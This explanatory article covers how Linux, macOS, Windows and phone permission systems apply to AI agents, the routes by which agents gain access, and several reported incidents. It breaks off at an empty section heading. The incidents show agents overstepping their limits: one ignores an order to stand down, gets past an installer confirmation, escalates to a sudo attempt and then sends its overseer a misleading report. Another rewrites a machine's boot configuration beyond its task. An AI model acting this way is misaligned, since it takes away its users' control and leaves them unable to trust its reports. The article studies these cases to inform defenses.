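# AI agents that gain new operating system permissions during a task

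## How do operating systems decide what a program may do, and how can an agent gain more?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or operating applications on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. People use agents to write software, tidy files, fill in spreadsheets and answer messages, often on their own machines and under their own accounts. An agent can finish a task with more access to the computer than it had at the start, for example by installing a program, running something as administrator, leading its user to approve a broad request, or changing the settings meant to restrain it.

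A permission, or grant, is a recorded decision that a program may use a given resource, such as files, the screen or another application. A permission prompt is a dialog that asks a person to make that decision. Privilege escalation means gaining, by any means, rights beyond those one was given. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs for its task.

The model only produces text, and a second program, the harness, turns that text into action. Pirch and colleagues illustrate this with a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness sends its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool to the model. The model replies with a structured line that names a tool, here a weather service, and the arguments for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record of the exchange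 and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

On each turn of the loop, the harness and the operating system can each check the command the model proposes. Before running the command, the harness can inspect it and refuse it or ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, its coding agent Codex asks before it edits files outside the project folder or runs a command that needs the network. If the harness runs the command, the operating system applies its own rules when the command tries to open a file or switch on the camera. The operating system treats the command as a program running under someone's account and cannot detect that a model chose it.

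*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) traces the problem to operating systems' assumption that a user or service has known privileges and stable intent. An agent picks its tools as it works and may behave differently from one week to the next. Older designs assumed that users would improvise while programs did roughly what their makers built them to do, but agents are programs that improvise too.

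### Linux and Unix: the account decides

Linux, like the Unix systems it follows, bases permissions on user accounts. Every running program carries the number of the account that started it. Every file has an owner, a group, and three sets of flags recording whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the program's account with the file's owner and group, then uses the matching set of flags to allow or refuse the request. This check does not depend on what the program is, who wrote it or why it needs the file.

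If the same person starts a text editor, a game and an agent, all three can access that person's documents, browser profile and stored keys. Linux has additions that confine individual programs, such as AppArmor and SELinux, but on most desktops a command typed into a terminal runs without a restrictive profile.

Linux and macOS also have an administrator account called root, for which the kernel skips nearly all of these checks. Root can change the whole system and read every user's files. Instead of logging in as root, people usually put the word sudo before a single command. The sudo program checks a configuration file to see whether the account may run that command as root, asks for the account's password as evidence that its owner is present, and then runs the command as root.

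Whether an agent can become root usually depends on choices people made before it started. After someone enters a correct password, sudo normally doesn't ask again for some minutes, so a command run soon afterward in the same terminal can go through without a prompt. An administrator can also turn off the password requirement, and many cloud machines are configured that way because nobody sits at their keyboards. Developers often run agents in containers, which are lightweight isolated environments. Programs in containers frequently run as root from the start, although root inside a container can do much less than root on the machine itself.

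The same division applies to installing software. A package is a bundle of software with instructions for installing it. System package managers, such as apt on Debian and Ubuntu, write to shared folders that only root may change, so they need sudo. Package managers for programming languages, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, can write to a project folder or the user's home folder instead. The user already owns those folders, so the kernel allows the installation without further approval. Homebrew, a popular package manager on the Mac, needs administrator rights once to create its own folder. It then makes the user's account the owner of that folder, so most later installs don't need a password.

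Unix developed on machines that many people shared, so its administrator barrier protects the system and other users from any one user's programs. It was never meant to protect a user's data from that user's own programs. A package that installs without a password can still run with all of the user's rights, and many package formats let a package run its own scripts during installation.

### macOS: a second check, for private data

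All of this also applies to macOS, because it is a Unix system, but Apple has added further checks. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), an explainer from a website about Macs, distinguishes three kinds of control that people tend to call "permissions". File permissions are the Unix flags, plus optional lists of more specific exceptions. Security controls include System Integrity Protection, introduced in 2015, which prevents even root from modifying system folders. They also include the app sandbox, which limits the files an app can reach according to terms its developer set in the app's signature. A system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) handles privacy protection.

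TCC took its current form in 2018. It controls access by application, whereas Unix checks only the account. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists what TCC protects: the camera and microphone, location, photos, contacts, calendars and reminders, files in the desktop, downloads and documents folders, and data that belongs to other applications. TCC produces the prompt on a Mac that asks whether an application may use the camera.

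Behind the dialog is a short chain of decisions, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) traced on macOS 26.4. When an application tries to list a folder or read a file in a protected place, a system service intercepts the request and passes it to TCC. TCC looks at the path, consults its database of approvals, checks the application's signature and returns a verdict. The order of the tests matters, as The Eclectic Light Company found by switching settings on and off:

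1. If the application has Full Disk Access, TCC allows the request and ignores any narrower setting.
2. If it does not, TCC applies the setting for that application and that folder.
3. If no such setting exists, macOS asks the user, and TCC keeps the answer for next time.

Broad grants override narrow refusals. If a user denies an application access to the Documents folder and later gives it Full Disk Access for some other reason, the application can then access that folder.

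In the later tests, which used a small app built for the purpose, only the ordinary file permissions applied to writing files in protected folders. An agent with no privacy grant can apparently put new files into Documents while macOS still bars it from listing what is there. The 2025 explainer, by contrast, described saving a file to a protected folder as also needing consent.

TCC also allows access when the user shows intent, for example by picking a file in the Open dialog or dragging it onto an application. This is sensible, since a person who chooses a file has consented to opening it, but it makes the record of permissions incomplete. The Eclectic Light Company showed that the Privacy & Security settings can list an application as blocked from a folder even while it is reading that folder, which it can do because the user once chose the folder in a dialog.

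Two of the grants, Full Disk Access and Accessibility, are much broader than the rest. According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, Full Disk Access opens all files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, Time Machine backups, and certain administrative settings for all users. Accessibility lets one application operate others. It exists for assistive technology, such as software that controls the mouse for someone who cannot. Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns that an application with this kind of control also gains access to contacts, calendar and other information. Agents that work by looking at the screen and clicking depend on this permission. For example, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* asks Mac users to grant ChatGPT both Accessibility and Screen Recording before it can use desktop applications.

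#### Whose request is it?

A command-line tool has no window in which to show a dialog and usually no entry of its own in the settings. TCC therefore traces the chain of programs that launched the tool back to an application with a graphical interface, and applies that application's grants. A command run in Terminal, the Mac's standard application for typed commands, gets Terminal's grants, and a helper program normally gets those of the application that started it.

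Giving one command-line tool Full Disk Access therefore means giving it to Terminal, and so to every command that a person or program runs there. The Eclectic Light Company considers this a real weakness and advises against keeping the grant longer than necessary. Makers of agent software still ask for it because they have little choice. Anthropic offers a plugin that connects its Claude models to iMessage, and the instructions tell users to grant their terminal Full Disk Access. AiMessage, an open-source tool for the same job, runs the same code whether a user starts it from a terminal or as an application. Its documentation says that starting it from a terminal requires giving the terminal access, while starting it as an application allows a much narrower grant to that application alone.

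Because macOS attributes an agent's actions to the app it was started from, the agent's privacy permissions depend on that app. An agent can read the user's mail if it is started from a terminal with Full Disk Access, but not if it is started from a code editor without that permission. Determining what an agent could access on a given day therefore requires knowing which app it was running in.

#### Two locks on the same door

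According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025), privacy controls can further restrict the access that file permissions allow but can never extend it. A request for a protected file succeeds only if the Unix flags allow it for the account, TCC allows it for the application, and no sandbox or system protection blocks it. An application with Full Disk Access therefore still cannot open a file that the account has no right to read.

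macOS can also block access to a file that the Unix flags allow the user to read. The Messages history, for example, is a database file in the user's own home folder, but according to AiMessage's documentation, it can't be opened without Full Disk Access. Becoming root does not normally help, since TCC checks the application at the head of the chain. An agent that obtains administrator rights therefore does not automatically obtain Full Disk Access, or vice versa. Reports that an agent has "full access" to a Mac often don't make clear which one they mean.

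TCC keeps a user's decisions in a database file. According to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a blog post about macOS 27, Apple has moved that file to a place where programs with Full Disk Access can no longer modify it. In earlier versions, a program with Full Disk Access could therefore use it to gain other permissions. macOS 27 also blocks other programs from some applications' data folders. The post's writer noticed this change when Terminal could no longer access Firefox's profile folder.

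### Windows and phones

Windows, like Unix, puts its main checkpoint between the user and the system. Someone who logs in with an administrator account receives a full and a reduced set of rights, and ordinary programs start with the reduced set. When a program needs more, User Account Control (UAC) shows a prompt. An administrator clicks yes or no, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials. By default, the prompt appears on a separate, dimmed screen that ordinary programs cannot click on, which matters if the program asking operates the mouse. Installers that write to the shared program folder trigger UAC, but installers that write only to the user's own profile and programs that read the user's documents do not.

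Phones restrict apps more than desktops do. On a desktop, the operating system's file check lets all of a person's programs share the same files. Android gives each installed app its own Linux user ID, so the same check keeps apps out of each other's files. Apple confines every third-party iPhone app to a sandbox. On both systems, an app must request access to the camera, contacts or location, and the prompt appears when the app first needs the resource. An agent inside a phone app therefore starts with very little access, and its user sees a prompt for most kinds of private data it later reaches. Desktop agents start with far more access, and Apple and Microsoft have only recently begun to adapt their desktop systems to them.

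### Access an agent already has

A desktop agent has much of its access without having to request it, because the application or user account it runs under already had that access. This inherited access can include the user's files on Linux or a terminal's Full Disk Access.

Online accounts are a third source of authority, and often the largest. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. The user signs in with an access token, which works like a long password for the account. An older "classic" token that covers repositories gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Fixing one bug in one repository needs perhaps a handful of those tools. The paper distinguishes authority that a user delegates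 in this way from authority issued to an agent under its own identity. When an agent has its own identity, its permissions are at least recorded separately from its user's.

An agent that uses inherited access receives no new permissions, so a workable test for a gain is to compare the records from before and after the task. These records cover privacy grants, sudo rules, installed software, stored tokens and the harness's own settings. If they match, the agent used access that was already there. For example, if a user gave Terminal access to their mail two years ago for a backup script, an agent that reads the mail through that grant has gained no new permission, even if the user is unpleasantly surprised.

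Whether an agent inherited its access or gained it during the task determines which remedies can work. A clearer permission prompt does nothing about inherited access, because no prompt appears. The only remedy is to give the agent less access from the start, for example through a separate account, a sandbox or a token for a single repository.

### Four routes to more

An agent can add to the permissions it inherited by installing software, obtaining administrator rights, receiving a permission that its user approves, or changing its own settings. Incident reports often describe an agent as having done something "on its own", but the meaning of that phrase depends on how the agent gained the permission.

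#### Installing software

Agents constantly install packages, and their users usually want them to. Some agents also install extensions to themselves. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source agents modelled on OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant released in November 2025. These agents can add "skills" from online marketplaces or modify their own code. A skill is mainly a set of written instructions for doing something with the tools an agent already has, but it can also include programs. The marketplaces offer more than a million skills. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

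A package installed under the user's account runs with the rights the agent already had, so it adds none itself. It can, however, give the agent the means to use those rights, and sometimes to acquire new ones. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed, without authorization, 107 skill directories from an outside repository and one package outside its project folder. The agent had no access to email, calendar or cloud services. The commands it attempted appeared to be steps towards installing a cloud provider's software and then setting up sign-in credentials, which, according to the paper, would have given it programmatic access to such services for the first time. The credentials, rather than the software, would have provided that access.

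Here "on its own" should mean that no person asked for the software or approved its installation. Many cases are less clear. A user who asks for a chart has not asked for a plotting library, though few would object to one, and a user who has set the harness to approve everything has in some sense approved the installation too. The operating system usually has no reason to prompt for approval, so the harness is the only place where a person could have refused. An account of such an incident therefore needs to include the harness's approval settings.

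#### Obtaining administrator rights

An agent that successfully runs a command through sudo can change the whole system while that command runs. It can also make lasting changes to other accounts or to the sudo rules. Most people think of this when they hear the term "privilege escalation".

For this route, "on its own" should mean that no person supplied a password or clicked a prompt for that command. Several different events fit that description. If the machine's owner had turned off the password requirement, the agent used a standing right, which is closer to inherited access than to a break-in. If sudo allowed the command because the user had typed a password a few minutes earlier for something else, the user was present but did not approve this command. If the agent exploited a flaw in the system, it gained access that nobody had given it, which is clearly escalation. An attempt that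 stops at the password prompt should be counted separately, because it is evidence about the agent's behaviour but does not change its access.

#### A grant the user approves

On macOS, an agent cannot grant itself a privacy permission; a person has to approve it. The Eclectic Light Company notes that these controls have no command-line interface and that the user has to make the choice in Privacy & Security. Apple supplies a command that clears existing permissions, after which applications have to ask again, but it cannot grant new ones.

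An agent can cause a permission request without being asked to. Its command may try to access a protected folder, which makes a dialog appear during the task. Or it may report that it is stuck and tell the user which setting to turn on. In both cases the user decides, but the agent has chosen the moment and, in the second case, written the explanation. This is quite different from a user seeking out a feature and accepting its conditions. The user approves in all these cases, so approval alone tells us little about any of them.

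TCC also ties each approval to an application, without recording the task that prompted it, and the approval lasts until someone revokes it. The Eclectic Light Company suggests reviewing the Full Disk Access list from time to time, because it tends to fill up with applications that no longer need access.

#### Changing the agent's own settings

The harness has its own rules about which commands may run without asking, which folders the agent may access, and which applications it may operate. These rules are commonly stored in files, which commonly belong to the user whose account the agent runs under. The kernel cannot distinguish an agent rewriting these files from the user editing them. The rewrite doesn't change the operating system's permission records, so inspecting those records would not reveal it.

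An agent harness is more exposed if it stores its rules where the agent can write to them. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced file access controls at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so the controls had no more authority than the agent they restricted. They also point out that safety instructions in an agent's text files work only if the model reads and follows them, and that later input can override them. In the *Ambient Persuasion* case, the agent overwrote its own skill registry, which removed all 17 original skills from the index. Anthropic's iMessage plugin accepts changes to who may message the assistant only from a terminal command, never from an incoming message. This keeps out strangers who send texts, but stopping an agent that can itself run terminal commands would take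 a further barrier.

Here, an agent acts on its own when it changes the settings without being told to. This is perhaps the clearest of the four cases, because few tasks call for changing them. But a user who tells an agent to ask fewer questions has invited such a change.

### An example: ChatGPT and Apple Messages

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a person's text messages, draft replies and send them. It works in the desktop app's agent modes, ChatGPT Work and Codex, but not in ordinary chats. Apple provides no special interface for this. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune the plugin relies on existing macOS capabilities. The plugin therefore needs general-purpose permissions to do a specific job.

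Published lists of those permissions differ slightly. Sataua lists AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access. AppleScript is Apple's language for controlling one application from another, and the macOS permission that governs it is called Automation. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* (2026), relying on Bloomberg, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) both list Full Disk Access, automation tools and the names of the user's contacts. MacRumors adds that the plugin uses Accessibility. The full list is most likely Sataua's three permissions plus access to contacts. The middle column below follows Apple's descriptions.

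| Permission | What it opens | What a typical request uses |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | All files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, backups, and some administrative settings for all users | The Messages history, often a single conversation |
| Accessibility | Control of the Mac through scripts and system commands | Control of one application, Messages |
| Automation (AppleScript) | Access to other applications and control of them | Sending a text through Messages |
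| Contacts (Engadget and MacRumors only) | The user's contacts | Names to match with numbers |

The Automation permission fits the task best because macOS requests the user's approval for each pair of applications. A user can therefore let ChatGPT control Messages and nothing else. The Accessibility permission fits less well because macOS does not limit it to one target application. ChatGPT's Computer Use settings list the desktop applications it may operate, so here the harness sets a limit that macOS does not.

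The mismatch is largest with Full Disk Access. Finding the date of a dinner in one conversation takes a few lines from one database, but the permission needed to read them gives access to nearly everything the user has stored. OpenAI does not seem wholly to blame for this, because developers who want to read the message history cannot request a narrower permission. Apple's privacy settings have separate entries for calendars, contacts, photos and reminders, but none for messages. That may be changing. The Eclectic Light Company reported in November 2026 that a test version of macOS 27.3 takes a new approach to Full Disk Access.

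OpenAI says that with the plugin, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index of the history and keeps the content on the Mac by default. Proton, a privacy company that sells a competing assistant, objects that macOS does not enforce these limits, and that a later update could make wider use of the same grant without a new prompt. Proton has an interest in saying so, but the point follows from how TCC works. Once an application has Full Disk Access, TCC does not check which files it needs or why. The remaining limits are in ChatGPT's harness, so a user who relies on them is trusting OpenAI and depending on there being no bugs and no malicious instructions that get through.

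Sending is more tightly controlled than reading. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), ChatGPT by default sends a message only after the user approves the text and recipients. The user can also choose to always allow sending to a particular chat, but OpenAI warns that this removes the last review. The user approves reading during setup, and the macOS part of that approval covers the whole message history at once, including messages written by other people, who were never asked. In a known fault, the confirmation required for sending may not appear if a task runs with ChatGPT's own "Full access" setting, which is a harness setting unrelated to Full Disk Access.

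Of the four routes, this is the one through the user's approval, and the agent did not take it on its own. Engadget remarks that, with so many steps, nobody would install the plugin by accident. But after ChatGPT has found the dinner date, it keeps Full Disk Access until the user revokes it in the settings, which Proton recommends doing whenever the plugin is not in use. By the rule of attribution, the grant would normally extend to helper programs that ChatGPT starts. The next task may have nothing to do with messages, such as a coding job, and unless ChatGPT's own sandbox prevents it, the agent will begin that task with inherited access to the whole disk.

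## What is on record about agents that installed software or raised their own privileges?

Users give ChatGPT's Messages plugin its access by approving several settings. Few public accounts describe agents that installed software or tried to get administrator rights without clear approval. Most come from people who built the agent or the model, which is probably why they had logs to publish. These cases differ from break-ins such as those in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), where the systems' owners had never given the agent access. An agent on its user's computer starts with access that the user chose to give it.

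### The University of Cincinnati incident

The fullest account, *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, comes from an epidemiology laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Diego Cuadros and Abdoul-Aziz Maiga published it in April 2026. Cuadros built and operated the system and was talking to the agent when the incident happened. The paper declares his involvement as a competing interest and bases its factual claims mainly on logs, with extracts in the appendices.

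#### Six agents and one refusal

The laboratory had fourteen active projects, eleven members besides Cuadros, and six agents. The main agent, Helix, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was always on, handled daily operations, and took instructions from Cuadros through the messaging app Telegram. A second agent, Atlas, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the work of the others. The remaining four did research, writing, data analysis and student mentoring. The laboratory deliberately used models from two companies because one may catch mistakes that the other tends to make.

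Atlas could review Helix's work but not interrupt it, because Atlas ran only when Cuadros opened a session. The two agents exchanged messages through shared files, which Cuadros relayed, so a reply could take from hours to a day. The files gave Cuadros a record he could read, but Atlas would see an unauthorized installation only after it had happened.

Helix could run any command its account allowed, and its harness passed commands to the computer without inspection or human approval. Helix's written guidelines required it to ask first about anything that would leave the machine and anything it was uncertain about, but also to "be resourceful before asking". The guidelines did not rank these instructions or mention installing software. According to Cuadros and Maiga, Helix had worked under these conditions for about two weeks, and its logs for that period contain no comparable installation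 or attempt at higher privileges. Two weeks is too short to estimate how often such events happen.

About six hours before the incident, Cuadros showed both agents information about a command-line tool from Google for working with email, calendars and documents. Helix recommended installing it immediately. Atlas objected that nobody had checked the tool or its security, and that the lab had no clear need for it. Cuadros agreed to defer. Atlas then messaged Helix to stand down, saying Cuadros had decided not to integrate the tool, which was slightly firmer than what he had agreed to. Helix acknowledged the message.

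The refusal was therefore only text that Helix had received. No setting blocked the tool, and no program checked Helix's later commands against the refusal.

#### Twelve minutes

The paper measures time from when Cuadros forwarded Helix a social media thread about the same tool. He sent it for discussion, as he often did with technical news. The thread's writer was addressing human developers and didn't ask for anything to be installed on the lab's machine, but included installation commands for readers to copy. The examples quoted in the paper match two of the commands in Helix's log, so part of what Helix did next was to follow published installation instructions.

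Cuadros then asked Helix whether it had any insights, a routine end-of-day question. Helix offered three. First, it said the lab's software was fragile, citing real configuration faults from that day. Second, it said the new tool's skills were the solution, which contradicted the decision it had acknowledged that afternoon or earlier. Third, it praised the team's feedback loop.

Cuadros answered "continué". He mixes Spanish and English in these conversations and says he uses the word to mean "keep talking". Helix replied in Spanish that, with his approval, it would proceed to install. It ran the first installation command in the same turn, before he could answer.

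Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continue" was ambiguous here, since Helix had just presented the tool as the answer to a problem. The evidence for what Cuadros meant is how he had normally used the word, and he is a party to the dispute. But even on the reading most favourable to Helix, "continue" could have approved only Helix's proposal to install the skills. Nobody had mentioned a cloud provider's software or administrator rights.

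The log in the appendix records six steps:

| Minute | What Helix attempted | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adding the tool's skills | Project folder | No installation: the installer asked for a confirmation that Helix could not give |
| 4 | Adding the same skills without the confirmation | Project folder | 107 new skills, and a registry without the lab's own skills |
| 6 | Setting up sign-in for the tool | Online account | Failure: the tool itself was not yet on the machine |
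| 7 | Installing the tool | Outside the project folder | Success |
| 9 | Setting up sign-in again | Online account | Failure: sign-in needed a cloud provider's software |
| 10 | Installing that software as administrator | Whole system | Refusal: Helix's account had no sudo rights |

The confirmation at minute 3 was an ordinary installer prompt, written on the assumption that a person would be at the keyboard. The tool's developers did not design it as a safeguard against agents. Still, it was the only step in the sequence that called for a human decision, and Helix's next command skipped it.

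The paper's main text condenses the log to five steps in order of rising privilege and describes Helix as answering each failure with a more privileged operation. In the full log, this is true of two of the three failures. After the first, Helix repeated the installation at the same level. The missing tool then led to an installation with wider reach, and the missing cloud software led to the attempt to act as administrator. Individually, most of these steps look like what a developer does when an installation guide doesn't work the first time. The sequence is serious because Helix had orders not to install the tool at all, and it never went back to Cuadros when the next step reached further than the last.

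The paper calls the installation at minute 7 "system-global", which may suggest that Helix had more power than it did. The installation succeeded even though Helix's account turned out to have no administrator rights, so it must have written to a folder that the account could already change. That folder was outside the project, so the package could affect other work on the machine. Only the last of the six steps required rights that the account lacked, and the operating system blocked it.

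At minute 12 Cuadros noticed that something was wrong, asked Helix what it was installing, and told it to stop, which it did. The log shows no commands in the two minutes between the refusal and his message, so it is unclear whether Helix would have looked for another way to install the cloud software.

#### What Helix gained

Helix attempted privilege escalation but did not achieve it. A comparison of the machine before and after shows that Helix had no sudo rights at either point. It also had no new sign-in credentials, because both attempts to set them up failed. It did end with 107 skills and one package that it had not had before.

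Cuadros and Maiga claim that Helix had no earlier access to email, calendar or cloud services, but their appendix lists calendar and email-drafting skills among the 17 that Helix already had. The two statements may be compatible, since drafting a message does not require access to a mailbox, but the claim is perhaps most reliable for cloud services.

The 107 "software components" in the paper's abstract were skill directories, according to its damage assessment. Judging by their names, 47 were for the tool's own functions, 10 were personas and 50 were recipes, meaning prepared ways of carrying out particular jobs. A single command installed all of them, so the number reflects how much the tool's publisher had put in one collection, not 107 separate choices by Helix.

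The same command overwrote the skill registry, and the lab's own entries were lost. This looks like a side effect, because the log records the overwrite as a result of the installation and contains no separate command to edit the registry. The original skills were still on disk in their 17 folders, alongside the 107 new ones.

#### What the overseeing agent caught

Atlas ran its next routine review about 18 hours after the incident. It listed the packages installed outside the project, found the one Helix had added, removed it, and sent Helix a formal correction. The lab added a "zero tolerance" section on system modifications to Helix's core instructions, and Helix acknowledged the new policy.

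Atlas had missed most of the damage because the skills were not the kind of package it had checked. All 107 folders remained on disk, where the platform could still have loaded them, and the registry still omitted the lab's own skills. A forensic review three days after the incident found both problems by examining the files. The lab then removed the folders, rebuilt the registry and confirmed that the 17 original skills were intact.

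So for more than two days, the lab had recorded the clean-up as finished while the machine was still altered. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that a post-incident review should compare the whole file system and the registry with their earlier state. That seems right, and it would have been easy here, since the registry was one file with 17 known entries.

They credit Atlas with detecting the package independently because it used a different model, had not seen the forwarded thread, and inspected the machine directly. Its session log supports the claim of direct inspection. Atlas was not the first to know about the installation, though. Cuadros had interrupted it 18 hours earlier, and Helix's message to Atlas about the failed installation carries the same 18-hour mark. Atlas's contribution was finding that one package was still on the machine.

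The lab adopted a weaker policy than Cuadros and Maiga recommend. They argue that the machine should enforce a refusal as a rule, and that each step up in privilege should need its own authorization. The recorded change is a new section in a text file of instructions, which an agent can acknowledge without following, as Helix did with Atlas's order to stand down.

#### Three explanations from the same agent

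Helix explained the incident three times, and the explanations differ.

When Cuadros told it to stop, Helix admitted an error and said it had taken "continué" for authorization. About 18 hours later, without being asked, it sent Atlas a report that described the incident as a technical fault. Helix wrote that the installation had failed because the cloud software was missing, that installing this software required sudo rights, and that the lab needed a good way to manage such dependencies. It presented the refusal at the last step as a problem for the lab to solve. The report was also wrong about the outcome, because the machine by then had 107 new skills and a new package. Someone who relied on the report would have had no reason to look for them.

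Helix gave its third explanation when Cuadros questioned it in a structured debrief. It called its conduct "a catastrophic error" and "a classic case of motivated reasoning". It said that the article had seemed so valuable that it overrode the order to stand down, and that it had seen the technical failures as obstacles rather than reasons to stop.

The debrief has problems, as does the report sent to Atlas, even though the debrief reads like a confession. Helix placed Atlas's order "earlier that day" in one passage but in another described the decision as based on what was known "yesterday". Helix also said that, just before the article arrived, it had concluded the lab's software was fragile. The logs confirm that day's configuration faults, but Helix's statement about them came after the article, so the timing of its conclusion rests on its word. The published excerpts from the debrief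 also omit Helix's recommendation, recorded in the logs six hours earlier, to install the same tool immediately. That recommendation weakens the explanation that a persuasive article changed the agent's course.

Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as a generated narrative, shaped by the questions and by everything Helix had read since the incident, and give the logs priority wherever the two might differ. They recommend structured questioning over an agent's unprompted report, which may repeat whatever framing the agent was using during the incident. Such questioning is useful for finding things to check, but the agent's agreement with the investigator is not independent evidence. Why Helix acted as it did remains an open question.

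The published logs are also incomplete, since the lab released excerpts and redacted some names, paths and credentials, though it offers the full material to researchers on request. Atlas's records corroborate part of the sequence. The evidence for the central facts (the order to stand down, the six steps, the refused administrator command and the changed registry) is about as good as one could expect from a single laboratory reporting on itself.

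### A desktop computer that no longer started

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI risk nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote an agent that left him unable to use a desktop computer. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reproduces a report on the incident by Thomas Claburn of The Register. The case is old for this field, and the agent used an early version of Anthropic's Claude. It is still useful because this agent caused much more damage than Helix did, even though it gained no rights that its account lacked.

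Shlegeris's harness, a few hundred lines of code, ran the model's commands on his laptop and returned the output. He asked the agent to open a secure connection from the laptop to his desktop, which ran Ubuntu Linux, but didn't give it the desktop's network address. He told The Register he had expected the agent to find the machine and then stop.

According to The Register's description of the log, the agent's first attempt to connect failed. The agent then searched the local network, tried several ways of identifying the desktop, and connected. It needed no password because the laptop already held a key that the desktop accepted. Connecting completed the task Shlegeris had given it.

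It then examined the desktop and started a large software update, which included the kernel. When the update took a long time, the agent looked into the delay. The update eventually finished, but the machine was not using the new kernel, so the agent edited the bootloader configuration. It then rebooted the computer, which failed to start.

The agent had the administrator rights for this because Shlegeris's account on the desktop could use sudo. The headline's phrase about an agent that "promotes itself" is therefore misleading, as one Slashdot reader pointed out at the time. The agent used the account's existing rights for a new purpose. Comparing the sudo rules before and after the task would have shown no change, even though the desktop no longer started properly.

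It is not clear that the agent did this on its own. Shlegeris was watching, and he wrote that by the time the agent was editing the startup configuration, he was "amused enough to just let it continue". Another Slashdot reader quoted standing instructions under which the agent did not need to ask before installing software and should generally carry on if it could do so without the user's help. If that quotation is accurate, Shlegeris had approved installations in general, though he had not asked for this one and did not expect it. In the Cincinnati case, by contrast, the last specific instruction about the tool was a refusal.

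Shlegeris's own statements contradict Neowin's report that his original request covered routine duties, including updating some software. His statements are the better source for what he asked. If Neowin's version were correct, the agent would only have done an assigned job badly.

The published accounts rely on the log and on Shlegeris, and include no later explanation by the agent. The agent investigated why the update was slow. Shlegeris wrote that it "got impatient" with the update, but nothing in the log could confirm impatience.

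### A scrollbar and some screenshots

Agents have become far more capable since then, and in a milder case from June 2026, a newer one took many steps to reach a small goal. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) described his first two days with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which he ran in Claude Code, the company's programming harness. He had noticed an unwanted horizontal scrollbar in a web application he was developing. He gave the agent a screenshot and asked it to look at the application's dependencies (the packages it was built on) to help find the cause.

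Willison expected the agent to read code, and had a hunch that the fault was in one dependency. When he came back to his computer after a few minutes away, he saw a window open in his regular Firefox browser and go to the faulty dialog. The agent later opened Safari too. He had not told it to use a browser, and had been fairly sure that it could not operate the mouse or keyboard inside one.

The agent had built its own way to take screenshots of browser windows, using a package that gives programs access to the Mac's graphics functions. Willison had not asked for that package. The tool the agent used can fetch a package for a single run without adding it to the project, so inspecting the project afterward might not have revealed it.

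The package probably gave the agent no new permission. If the screenshots showed what was in the browser, the agent had most likely inherited the Screen Recording permission from Willison's terminal, which would have received it earlier for some other purpose. The package gave the agent a way to use that permission. Willison had underestimated what his agent could do because he was thinking of the tools he had given it.

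This was a useful attempt to diagnose a fault, and Willison describes it with more fascination than alarm. His evidence is good because he watched the windows open and took a snapshot of the terminal while the agent was working, so he did not have to rely on the agent's explanation. But if a private conversation had been open beside the browser, the same behaviour could have captured it, even though it had nothing to do with the scrollbar.

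### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Each of these accounts describes a single session that became public because someone thought it worth writing up. A company that monitors its own agents can review far more sessions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that earlier versions had sometimes sought elevated permissions. It also reported that automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions.

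A completion is one model response, and a long task can involve hundreds, so the share of tasks with such an attempt could be considerably higher than 0.01%. The percentage also covers attempts to get around restrictions of any kind, including failed ones, so it is a poor measure of how often an agent ended a task with more access. It comes from Anthropic staff's own work and reflects their particular tasks and restrictions. An agent in a lab like the one in Cincinnati, where the harness checked nothing, would have had fewer restrictions to get around.

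## Did Meta's Muse read a Mac user's messages without permission?

Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine *Inc.*, complained in September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had read his private messages. He had screenshots and his memory as evidence, whereas Anthropic and the Cincinnati laboratory could check logs of what their agents had done. Aten had most likely given Muse Full Disk Access at some point. But Muse has a separate setting for messages, which he says he declined, so Full Disk Access doesn't settle whether he agreed to let it read them.

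Muse is a general-purpose personal agent that Meta launched that month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a supervising program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user, and that users can limit a permission to one task, service or period. The agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which, as Fast Company Middle East reported, also stores the user's data. On 18 September Meta released a Mac version that can work with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail. Gruber's *I'll Wait* (2026) explains that people must download it from the web because Apple's rules keep most apps with such powers out of the Mac App Store.

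### The complaint and the reply

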